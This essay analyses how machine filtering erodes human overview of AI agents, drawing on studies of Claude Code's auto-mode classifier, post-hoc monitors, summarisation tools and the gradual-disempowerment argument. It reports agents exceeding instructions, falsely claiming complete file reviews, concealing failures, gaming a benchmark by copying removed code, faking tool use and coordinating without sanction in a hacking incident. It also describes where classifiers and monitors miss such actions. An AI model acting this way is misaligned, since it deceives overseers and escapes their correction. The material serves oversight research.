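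The researchers would ask everyone only at the end what share of the 10,000 claims were of each type and how often the model was wrong about the claims it kept. They would also record who reported the fault unprompted, how soon, and how many nonexistent faults people reported.

Such a test would need many more people than the Lego experiment had. If 60 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another would find the fault, the test would need about 42 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Four groups would require 168 people, who would do 8,400 hours of skilled work at ten minutes a claim.

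If people who read the model's selection and people who read a random sample were equally good at describing the whole, and equally good at finding the fault when everyone saw the same six examples, that would be strong evidence against premise 3. The model could still keep faulty claims from reaching people, but a modest audit sample would fix most of that problem. If the people who read the model's selection did worse even with the same six examples, they would also need to see ordinary claims regularly so they could recognize odd ones.

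An insurer could run a cheaper version with last year's claims, using a fault that it has since found and corrected.

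## What reaches the people who oversee AI agents

The experiments with robots and small teams involved far fewer decisions than AI agents now make. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the most-used internal platform at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. These agents made more than a billion decisions that month, according to company figures published in September and reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Software screened each decision before the agent carried it out, and blocked about 1 in 47,000. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the same numbers. Looking at every decision for one second would have taken about 1,600 people working full time for the whole month.

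Human review is scarce even for finished work. As Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, so their work, like that of the insurer's clerks, will increasingly consist of exceptions.

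Some filter is therefore unavoidable at this scale. It could be as simple as a random draw, but in the systems Anthropic describes, a model usually selects what people see.

### When the agent asks

Much of the published evidence concerns Claude Code, a coding agent that Anthropic says people use for an average of 20 hours a week. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code stops mid-task to ask its user a question more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A Claude model classified the reasons for stopping. Claude Code stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases, to collect test results or other diagnostic information in 21 per cent, to ask about a vague request in 13 per cent, and to request approval or confirmation before acting in only 11 per cent.

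A user can learn from an agent's questions where it found the task unclear, but not where it was confident and wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the ones on her own machine. The agent could have asked which ones she meant if it had noticed the ambiguity.

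Users can also interrupt an agent without waiting for it to ask a question, and the evidence on interruptions goes somewhat against the argument that machine allocation erodes overview. People new to Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions and interrupt it in 5 per cent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops). By their 750th session, they skip approvals more than 40 per cent of the time, but they also interrupt more often, in about 9 per cent of turns. Anthropic infers that they have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, they know enough about the agent's work to notice trouble without approving every action.

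In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, which fits this interpretation. But another 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and the study did not count the faults that users let pass. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have been good at overseeing agents from the start.

People also seem to be less involved when the work is harder. Among agents that other companies build on Claude, people had some part in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

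### Asking about everything

The best reason for filtering is that people who must approve everything stop reading the requests, a problem Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests according to Anthropic's engineers, and 97 per cent according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

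Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people aren't reading them. More tellingly, users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval. Each plan covers many steps, so people may examine requests more carefully when there are fewer of them and each covers more.

Anthropic also tested attention directly by having 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in an environment set up for the study. In each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands, while a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) stopped 89 per cent. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

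The testers also did not make up for the classifier's weaknesses. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5 per cent, compared with almost 15 per cent of the commands it caught. Using both would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943. On this task, sending people the cases that were hardest for the classifier would have achieved almost nothing.

Anthropic was comparing its own new feature with the alternative, and the testers had nothing to lose if a command did damage. A developer protecting her own company's database would probably do better. Each command was also obviously dangerous, so the study shows that people overlook such danger in a single action. It doesn't show whether people who see every request learn something about the agent's habits.

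Many people had already chosen to stop reviewing requests. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a permission request, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Without a machine's filter, then, people would often rely on a much cruder one of their own, although those who switch off the checks at least know they have done so.

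### A classifier in place of the person

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that in this mode Claude "makes permission decisions on your behalf", which is fairly close to a definition of AI-led allocation.

Fixed rules let the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without a check by the classifier. The classifier, itself a Claude model, checks everything else, including most system commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that these cannot lead it to a bad decision.

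When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and normally looks for a safer way to proceed. The agent may ask the user for permission, but the system automatically brings in a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. An agent could therefore have 19 actions blocked in a session without the system alerting anyone, as long as no three blocks were in a row.

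The user mostly sees the finished work and whatever the agent chooses to ask about. She doesn't have to review the actions that the classifier allowed, or most of those it blocked, even though she might learn a good deal from 19 blocked actions about how the agent was interpreting her instructions. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10 per cent of sessions include at least one blocked action. The user can still look up every edit to the project's files, if she thinks to.

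Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and the classifier let through 17 per cent of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For instance, a user might have asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change without agreeing to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

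Case-by-case routing can hide this kind of clustering, although 17 per cent of 52 is only about nine actions. Anthropic's staff found the pattern by collecting actions that employees had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, and then comparing the classifier's mistakes. A user who saw only her own sessions would have had little chance of finding it. But the staff didn't need to read ordinary actions, because they could work from a collection of known faults.

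Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones the classifier had missed. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The improvement extended to attacks that Apollo had kept back. This helped because someone was looking for the classifier's weak spots, as with the online workers who earned money by catching a classifier out.

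Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety software, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users were not randomly assigned to the two modes. Because only flagged sessions were compared, neither figure would include faults that the software couldn't recognise.

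### Which records people read

Anthropic also monitors its internal agents after they have acted. According to Mint, this second monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach people. Reading every flagged transcript at ten minutes each would take more than 400 full-time staff, so it makes sense to rank them. But the reviewers see only the cases that software ranks as most serious, not the other flagged transcripts or the far larger body of work that the monitor never flagged.

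People who read only those 50 could learn a lot about the agents' worst behaviour and almost nothing about their ordinary behaviour. If 500 of the flagged transcripts shared a minor fault, and none ranked high enough to reach a person, the reviewers would never see it. If they instead read 50 flagged transcripts chosen at random, they would have only about a 3 per cent chance of seeing two examples of the fault, and would miss most of the serious cases. Adding an audit sample of several hundred would work much better, as in the earlier invented example. With so few reviewers for so many records, changing how the software selects transcripts would achieve little unless people also read more of them.

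However, Anthropic designed the monitor partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, and software that compares thousands of transcripts could catch such behaviour where a person reading 50 could not. If the monitor does this well, people may need only to act on its findings, as critics of premise 5 would say. But the number of transcripts it flags doesn't show how many faults it misses. To estimate that, someone would have to plant known faults or search the unflagged transcripts.

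A case from July 2026 shows that the coordination such a monitor would have to detect can be widespread. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, with Redwood Research, into the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents in separate computing environments had taken part in unsanctioned coordination. A reviewer who read one agent's record would have seen at most part of this, but this does not show that any filter kept the rest from OpenAI's staff.

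A company that supplies models to others may know even less about what agents are doing. When customers build their own agents on Claude, Anthropic cannot reliably tell which actions belong to the same session, so it analyses each action separately. It estimated that only 0.8 per cent of actions were irreversible, which is reassuring about single actions but not about a series of actions that each look harmless. Choosing better which records to read would not solve this, because the records do not reliably show which actions belong together.

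### What an orchestrating agent passes up

An agent, called the orchestrator, can also divide its job among other agents, called subagents, and collect their results. A person who deals only with the orchestrator won't learn about a subagent's failures, doubts or shortcuts unless the orchestrator reports them or she reads the logs.

Auto mode checks these handoffs in both directions. Inside a subagent's session, the orchestrator's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so any task looks as if a person had authorised it. The classifier therefore checks the task before the subagent receives it. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews the subagent's whole history of actions and attaches a warning to the results if something looks wrong. Anthropic's engineers chose to send that warning to the orchestrator. At the insurer, this would be like sending warnings about a clerk's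 work only to the colleague who had asked her to do it.

This is reasonable if the orchestrator can deal with the problem, and sending every warning to a person would bring back the fatigue. But this arrangement makes the person's knowledge of the subagents depend on how faithfully the orchestrator reports on them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed their failures, for example by fabricating a file or replacing a source they couldn't reach. They also cite failures in which one agent didn't pass on information that another needed. Even an accurate report would leave out most of the work, and the person would not know what was missing. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking such reports against the raw logs. An organisation that can't check every report could check a random sample.

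### How overseeing wears down the overseer

Better filters would not solve the problem that most concerns Mitchell and colleagues, which is that people get worse at overseeing agents by doing it. The user of an agent has to pursue her own goal while also authorising steps, judging whether they are safe, and following a plan that may change faster than she can read. She copes by taking short cuts. In one study that they cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. (Close attention to plans, which the 39 per cent rejection rate suggests, is therefore only useful if the agent keeps to them.)

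As the user does less of the work herself, the skills she needs to judge it fade, much as Bainbridge described for plant operators. Beginners may never acquire those skills. Experts are vulnerable too, especially slightly outside their speciality, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in a language that is new to her. The user also loses track of what is happening as she takes less part in it, like the people in Endsley and Kiris's experiment.

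Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop through training. Developers train models on people's feedback and judge deployed agents partly by whether users approve of their work. A tired overseer may approve a confident, fluent summary without examining it. If developers count her approval as success, training rewards confident summaries that are easy to skim, and these make the next overseer less careful. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval stops being a good sign of correctness. An agent that could predict which parts of its work its overseer wouldn't inspect might even learn to confine its failures to those parts.

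They call this loop "potential" and don't cite an experiment that follows the whole loop. Some of the links have evidence, such as research in which users preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily. Auto mode could weaken the loop by removing many careless approvals from the record. But no human would then have judged the actions it allows, so retraining could preserve the classifier's mistakes, as it could at the insurer.

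One of the three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while its plan unfolds. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This shows that adapting is harder, but not that people won't adapt, and the experienced Claude Code users who interrupt more often may be an example of people adapting.

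Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that using an explanation takes the same abilities that people are losing. Explanations can also be wrong, and no interface removes the fatigue of a long session. Some people expect that well-aligned AI (systems that reliably do what people intend) will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now, and that training on people's preferences can't replace oversight if people prefer outputs that make them less sceptical.

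Mitchell and colleagues suggest that developers have the overseer record her own view before she sees the agent's, and group related actions so that she can review them together. Organisations could schedule breaks, have staff regularly do the work unaided, and make sure that reviewers don't benefit from approving actions. They could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that tracking reviewers in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike interfaces that stop them relying too much on AI.

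Most of this concerns attention and skill, so it only partly supports the argument about overview. A planted error, for instance, tests only whether the overseer notices faults in what she reads. Grouping related actions helps overview more, because it lets her see how one action affects another. But Mitchell and colleagues also want to save people's attention for decisions that need human judgement, which means sending them fewer routine actions. That should help a tired overseer, but she would have less idea of what is normal.

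### Checks that could not have found the fault

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how people check an agent's work when it reaches them unfiltered. They asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed automatic checks in two, and had a defect that the checks missed in two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read all the code and requirements, run the code on their own examples, and question the agent.

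In one task, the program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this defect. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Two participants produced no usable outcome for their last task. One of those tasks involved a silent defect, so 71 silent-defect tasks were left to analyse.

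| How far participants got by checking against the requirements | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 of 71 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, making 28 in all, or 39 per cent. They failed to fix the other 43. In 28 of those failures, they had done extra checks but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. They had relied entirely on the compulsory checks in only six. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

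Participants missed defects even though they could see everything they needed to find them, so showing people more of an agent's work is not enough to make them find its faults. But the exercises were short and the defects planted, and detection ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. Each defect was also within a single piece of code, so the experiment didn't test whether people would notice a pattern across many pieces.

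Participants' programming knowledge seems to have mattered more than their familiarity with agents. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, whereas experience with agent tools made no measurable difference. This fits Mitchell and colleagues' concern about skill, and suggests that people won't become good overseers just by using agents more.

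Participants also improved after seeing how their first three solutions had performed. They fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but their checks tended to be better aimed, and they recognised more of the defects. Practice may explain some of the improvement. But if learning about past failures taught them what to look for, people who never hear how the cases a machine handled turned out will lack that help.

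Seeing the agent fail may also help, at least briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, because just six people contributed to the second count and participants did no better overall on silent defects after a visible failure than on those before one.

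If the effect is real, filtering has another drawback. A classifier that blocks an agent's bad actions without telling the user also hides failures that might have made her check the agent's other actions more carefully. An experimenter could test this by showing some users a list of blocked actions after each session, then planting a silent defect in the next session.

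## Whether summaries and rotation can restore overview

A list of blocked actions would give overseers more to read when they already have more than they can get through. This leads to the strongest objection to the argument about overview, which is that organisations have always filtered what reaches the people in charge. No claims manager ever read 1,000 claims a week. Herbert Simon (1971) observed in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* that abundant information makes attention scarce, so people have to ration their attention carefully (quoted in Jonaityte and Warglien, *Attention and Organizations*). The economist Martin Shubik added that the best information system isn't necessarily the one that processes the most data, according to Hapgood's *Designing Organizations for an Information Rich World* (2018). On this view, a model that directs people's attention well does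 what good organisations have always tried to do.

A fair comparison therefore sets the overview people have under machine allocation against the overview the same number of people would have without it. The earlier estimates support the objection for linked faults, which a small staff would mostly miss anyway, but not for faults that repeat across many cases.

Older filters also differed from a router in that people did the filtering. A manager who saw only the exceptions got them from clerks who had read the ordinary claims, so she could ask them what was normal. When a model handles the ordinary claims, she is no worse informed than before, but she can no longer ask someone who has read them.

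### Summarising the whole flow

Software might be able to answer her instead. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio*, summarises large numbers of conversations with Claude in five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short answer to a set question, such as what task the user wanted done.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers whose numbers are close together.
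3. A model reads a sample of answers from each group and gives the group a title and description.
4. A model sorts these groups into broader ones, so that a few dozen categories at the top lead down to thousands at the bottom.
5. An analyst explores the groups as a map or a tree. Authorised staff can open a group and read examples.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices. At that rate, processing a billion records would cost about $490,000, far less than paying people to glance at each one.

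Clio looks for patterns across many users. After giving Claude the ability to operate a computer, Anthropic built a second system to examine one user's activity in depth. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) gives the example of a request to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm, which generates fake clicks to defraud advertisers. A model summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens (short pieces of text), so hundreds of summaries fit into a single prompt. A model then reports on the user's overall behaviour and cites particular interactions for a person to check.

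Both systems describe all the records they process, including those no router would send to a person, so they address premise 2 of the argument, that people receive only a selected part of the whole. They also bear on premise 5, since software may notice patterns that overseers would otherwise have to find themselves.

### Faults that single records hid

Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of these conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that someone was coordinating them to produce spam, and removed them. Clio also showed that Anthropic's safety classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, a weakness that would be hard to spot from any one translation.

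Newer tools apply the idea to agents. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) breaks agents' records into single actions, summarises them, places similar ones close together on a map, and highlights the areas where one group of agents has more actions than the others. The researchers used it on Commit0, a test in which agents must rewrite code that the testers have removed. The model MiniMax-M2.5 stood out for how often it looked through the project's history. It was copying the original code, which the testers had left there. After the loophole was closed, the model's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 per cent, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

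Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another test. It classified the action as routine and identified the problem only after they gave it a report of the issue. Looking at a project's history is usually routine, so the action became suspicious only when one model did it far more than others.

They also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching a genuine case of misbehaviour.

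| Test | In Hodoscope's suggested order | In random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench, where agents can pass only by cheating | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench, with the project history exposed | 3 | 29 |

The saving is large, but random reading also did quite well because cheating was common. Both columns assume that the reviewer already knows which group of agents to look at and recognises misbehaviour on sight. In this measurement a fixed rule identified the misbehaviour, and in the case studies the reviewers were the tool's own developers. Hodoscope also relies on differences between groups, so a fault that every group shared equally would not stand out.

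### How accurate the groups are

Anthropic's reviewers compared 200 of Clio's summaries with the original conversations and judged 96 per cent accurate. Accuracy was 93 per cent for ordinary conversations and 98 per cent for ones that safety software had flagged. Most of the errors occurred in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. This is worrying for the oversight of agents, whose sessions can be very long.

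In another test, Clio sorted 19,476 invented conversations into 20 broad topics with 94 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was 84 per cent for conversations on harmful subjects. But the researchers gave Clio the correct list of broad topics, so the result shows that it can file conversations under known headings, which is easier than discovering a heading nobody had thought of. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for rare behaviour and can't prove that a pattern is absent. They treat its findings as leads for people to investigate.

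Staff judged 96 per cent of the computer-use monitor's summaries of single interactions accurate enough, and 98 per cent complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. Reports on a user's overall behaviour were harder to check. When reviewers agreed that a report pointed to a possible violation, they read the interactions it cited and a random sample of the rest. Sumers and colleagues found the reports highly reliable when checked this way, but the procedure is much better at exposing false alarms than missed violations. To find out how often a harmless-sounding report concealed a problem, reviewers would also have to check the records behind some of the harmless-sounding reports.

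### What the summaries leave out

One objection to relying on summaries is that the machine chooses the categories and what to omit. People receive some information about every case, but the machine now selects which features of each case they see instead of which cases they see. When Claude summarises Claude's conversations, the overview also depends partly on the system that people are trying to oversee.

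Clio's groups depend on which attribute it extracts from each conversation. Grouping by task would separate windscreen claims from flood claims, but probably wouldn't separate one garage chain's invoices from another's. Hodoscope deliberately removes task-specific details, which would include the surcharge on the second page, so that similar actions are grouped together. The problem is worse if the model that decides claims also summarises them, because a model that misses the surcharge when paying a claim will probably miss it in the summary too.

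Categories can also go out of date. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a technical report by the system's developer, describes software that sorts millions of agent steps into groups. The software assigns new steps to the existing groups, whose definitions stay the same until somebody publishes new ones. Dar warns that an old set of groups can impose "a stale lens on new data".

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission is harder to catch than an invented fact because the summary contains nothing to check. Their method tests whether a summary depends on a particular fact in the source, but someone has to choose that fact first. *OmitEHR* (2026), which looks for omissions in summaries of hospital records, learns what matters from clinicians' past summaries. This seems a sensible way to catch a missing allergy, but it would do little to catch a kind of fault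 that clinicians had never thought worth mentioning.

### What agents leave out of their own reports

Agents' accounts of their own work are even less reliable. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and describe how they had done it. All the files would have fit in each model's working memory. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

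By this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 per cent of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5 per cent it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the planted defects, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted the gap missed even more, 77 per cent, but their readers knew to look further.

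In a separate experiment with six of the models, making agents delegate to subagents led them to read more files. When a review was still incomplete, however, the agents failed to disclose this in 83 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A person who relied on the orchestrating agent's report would therefore have had little warning that the review was incomplete.

Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than for agents' work in general. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 reports from real programming sessions, or 37 per cent. Among the claims that agents retracted after users challenged them, the most common problem was overstated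 success.

A report can also mislead without containing a false statement. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a case study in which research agents ran many nearly identical experiments, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this selection in passing or not at all. A system that summarised thousands of such reports would give people a tidy but wrong picture, so it should summarise records of what the agents did instead.

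### Bringing in a separate model

A separate model can check a report against those records. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra and a checklist of the ways reports go wrong. On 419 real reports, it scored 93 per cent on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 80 per cent when given the same records but only a general request to find unfaithful claims.

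So a separate checker would fix much of the problem with agents' reports. But the checklist came from cases in which users had already found an agent at fault, and that knowledge presumably accounts for much of the improvement. Similarly, when Zhong and colleagues gave automated judges descriptions of the cheating that people had discovered with Hodoscope, the weaker judges improved by up to 6.5 points on a standard measure of detection. A second model seems good at applying what people have learned about faults but less dependable at noticing new kinds.

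A second model may share the first model's blind spots, especially if the two learned from similar data. Some checks avoid this by using no model. Smyth and colleagues measured which files an agent had opened by matching lines of text against the record, so a fluent report from the agent could not affect the result. But the record has to be sound, and they cite METR's finding that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident showed clear evidence of faked tool use.

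### Letting people choose the questions

People can instead ask their own questions about the full set of records. Taxi keeps the full text of every step, so an engineer can count how often an error appears or compare agents' behaviour before and after an update. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends asking, for instance, what changed across all the transcripts after a given date, which nobody could tell from a single transcript.

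This reduces people's dependence on the machine's categories and takes little effort once the records exist, but it can be hard to know what to ask. In an example from the same guide, a model did unexpectedly badly on a cybersecurity test. Researchers read a few transcripts and found that the agent had refused to take key steps, often calling them "too dangerous". Some of the refusals contained no obvious keyword, so a simple search could have missed them. After reading these few transcripts, the researchers knew to ask about refusals in all the others.

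A query can also find only what is in the record. If the insurer's model reads only the first page of an invoice and enters the figure there as the total, the database will show that the insurer paid the full amount. Sorting payments by garage would reveal nothing odd, and someone would have to check the invoices to find the error. Agents are easier to oversee in this respect when ordinary software, rather than the agent, records each action.

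### Rotating people through unfiltered work

Rotation could help staff learn what questions to ask. Each of them would regularly work on cases that no model had selected, which addresses premise 3, that people form their overview from what reaches them. Rotation differs from an audit sample mainly in that the insurer would use it to teach every clerk what ordinary claims look like, as well as to find errors.

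Suppose five clerks take weekly turns reading 60 of that week's 1,000 claims, chosen at random. The clerk records her own decision on each claim before seeing the model's, but the model's decision stands. At ten minutes a claim, this takes ten hours a week. If four claims a week contain the surcharge error and clerks always notice it, there is a 76 per cent chance that at least one clerk will have seen it at least twice after 20 weeks. If one clerk did all the reading, the chance would be 96 per cent. Rotation spreads knowledge among more people but makes it less likely that the same person will see a fault repeat.

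Rotation would lead to more wrong decisions on difficult claims if the clerks don't have ten hours a week to spare. At half an hour per claim, 20 difficult claims a week would go back to the model. If clerks are right on 85 per cent of these and the model on 70 per cent, that means three more wrong decisions a week, or 60 over the 20 weeks. Correcting the surcharge error would prevent four a week, so it would take another 15 weeks to offset those 60 through this correction alone. The case for rotation is stronger if there are several such faults, and weaker if mistakes on disputed claims are more serious than small underpayments.

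Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotation, including between work with and without AI, but mainly to prevent fatigue and loss of skill, and they don't test it. Their version wouldn't necessarily restore overview, since a programmer who writes code unaided on Fridays keeps her skill without learning what the agents did that week. To learn that, she would have to read agent sessions from start to finish, including the routine ones. With thousands of agents at work, even a good rotation would teach people only about common faults.

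### Seeing one another's cases

Letting reviewers see one another's cases also addresses premise 3, and it takes less work if they share only what puzzled them. In the invented example with 100,000 cases, only five faulty ones reached the 20 reviewers. If each reviewer recognises the fault half the time, the chance that at least one of them spots it twice is only about 12 per cent. If they all post oddities on a shared list, the chance that it contains at least two of the faulty cases is 81 per cent. The model selects the same cases either way, so the gain comes entirely from pooling.

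Suppose each of 20 reviewers posts notes on 5 of her 250 cases. Everyone then has 100 notes to read, which at half a minute each takes the whole group about 17 hours. Reading full files would take far longer, and most people would stop. Sharing them could also expose customers' private details to more staff, which is one reason Anthropic lets only a few employees read the conversations behind Clio's groups.

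There is some evidence that people find this kind of sharing useful. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) examines records of AI behaviour that users post publicly, and suggests that some post them to find out whether what they saw was unusual. Ordinary databases of AI incidents contain too few of these cases. But people post what strikes them as strange, so the collection is weak evidence of how common any behaviour is. The aviation experiment with shared displays is better evidence that sharing information improves awareness, although its participants were managing traffic together, not looking for a machine's mistakes.

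Sharing doesn't change which cases the model sends to people, so premise 2 still holds. If the router had sent the reviewers none of the faulty cases, their shared list would have contained none. A shared list would be more useful to the clerks who take turns with random claims. If they noted every odd invoice where the others could see it, their chance of finding the surcharge error twice in 20 weeks would rise from 76 to 96 per cent, the same as if one clerk had read them all.

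## From lost overview to gradual disempowerment

Rotation and shared lists can help one organisation recover some of its overview. Gradual disempowerment would happen on a much larger scale, across the economy, culture and government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen. Lost overview is not one of its main premises, so connecting the two takes extra steps, not all of which are strong.

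### Why institutions have needed people

Economies, cultures and states mostly give people at least some of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues think this is partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have needed people to function. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour and consumer spending is about 70 per cent, so businesses need people as both workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, which gives them a reason to fund schools, and they need soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers to spread them.

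AI could remove this need. If it did most of the work, little income would reach people as wages, and governments could rely on taxes from AI profits, as some states rely on oil revenue and respond less to their citizens. AI systems could also produce and spread ideas whether or not these were good for people. None of this would require an AI to seize power, because companies and states would be following ordinary incentives.

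The losses could also reinforce one another. A government might replace lost wages by taxing AI and paying everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies could use their profits from AI to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become permanent and, in the worst case, leave people unable to meet their basic needs.

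They add that society could drift away from human interests even if each AI system did what its designers specified. Similarly, the argument about overview is that oversight can weaken even when each routing decision is right.

### What the paper says about delegation

Kulveit and colleagues discuss delegation to AI at length, but not the routing of individual cases between people and machines. The table separates their claims, most of which are predictions about what might happen, from the steps that must be inferred.

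| Step | Do Kulveit and colleagues make it? |
|---|---|
| Competition pushes organisations to delegate decisions to AI and reduce human oversight | Yes |
| AI does work too fast, on too large a scale and in too complex a way for close human oversight | Yes |
| AI systems curate and interpret the culture and news that people receive | Yes |
| Politicians and oversight boards keep their powers on paper while AI systems do much of the governing | Yes |
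| A model chooses which cases reach people, who lose their overview as a result | No, inferred |
| Systemic faults then go unnoticed, which reduces human influence | No, inferred |

They argue that people would stop understanding these systems mainly because of speed and complexity. Selection can also cause this, even when the work is slow and simple, as it does at the insurer.

### The right to decide and control over decisions

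Economists have studied how someone can keep the right to decide while losing control. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board of directors, but top executives may dominate the board. Those executives, in turn, often rubber-stamp what the company's divisions propose.

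In the model, a superior and a subordinate have to choose a project from several that look alike until someone investigates. Each decides how much effort to put into investigating, and more effort makes them more likely to learn what the projects are worth. The subordinate then recommends his favourite. If the superior is informed, she picks her own favourite. Otherwise she accepts his recommendation, because some projects are too bad to risk choosing blindly and his favourite will probably be reasonably good for her too. In that case he has real authority, even though she could overrule him.

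Write $E$ for the probability that the superior is informed and $e$ for the probability that the subordinate is. The subordinate effectively decides with probability

$$(1-E)\,e$$

An overseer at the insurer may have the right to overrule all 1,000 claims decisions but know about only the 150 claims that the model sends her. If we treat $E$ as 0.15 and $e$ as 1, the model has real authority over 85 per cent of the claims.

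The theory also gives a reason why she might not look at the rest even if she could. Let $B$ be the value of the superior's favourite project, and $\alpha$ the share of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. According to Aghion and Tirole, she investigates until the cost of a little more effort equals its benefit, which is proportional to

$$(1-\alpha e)\,B$$

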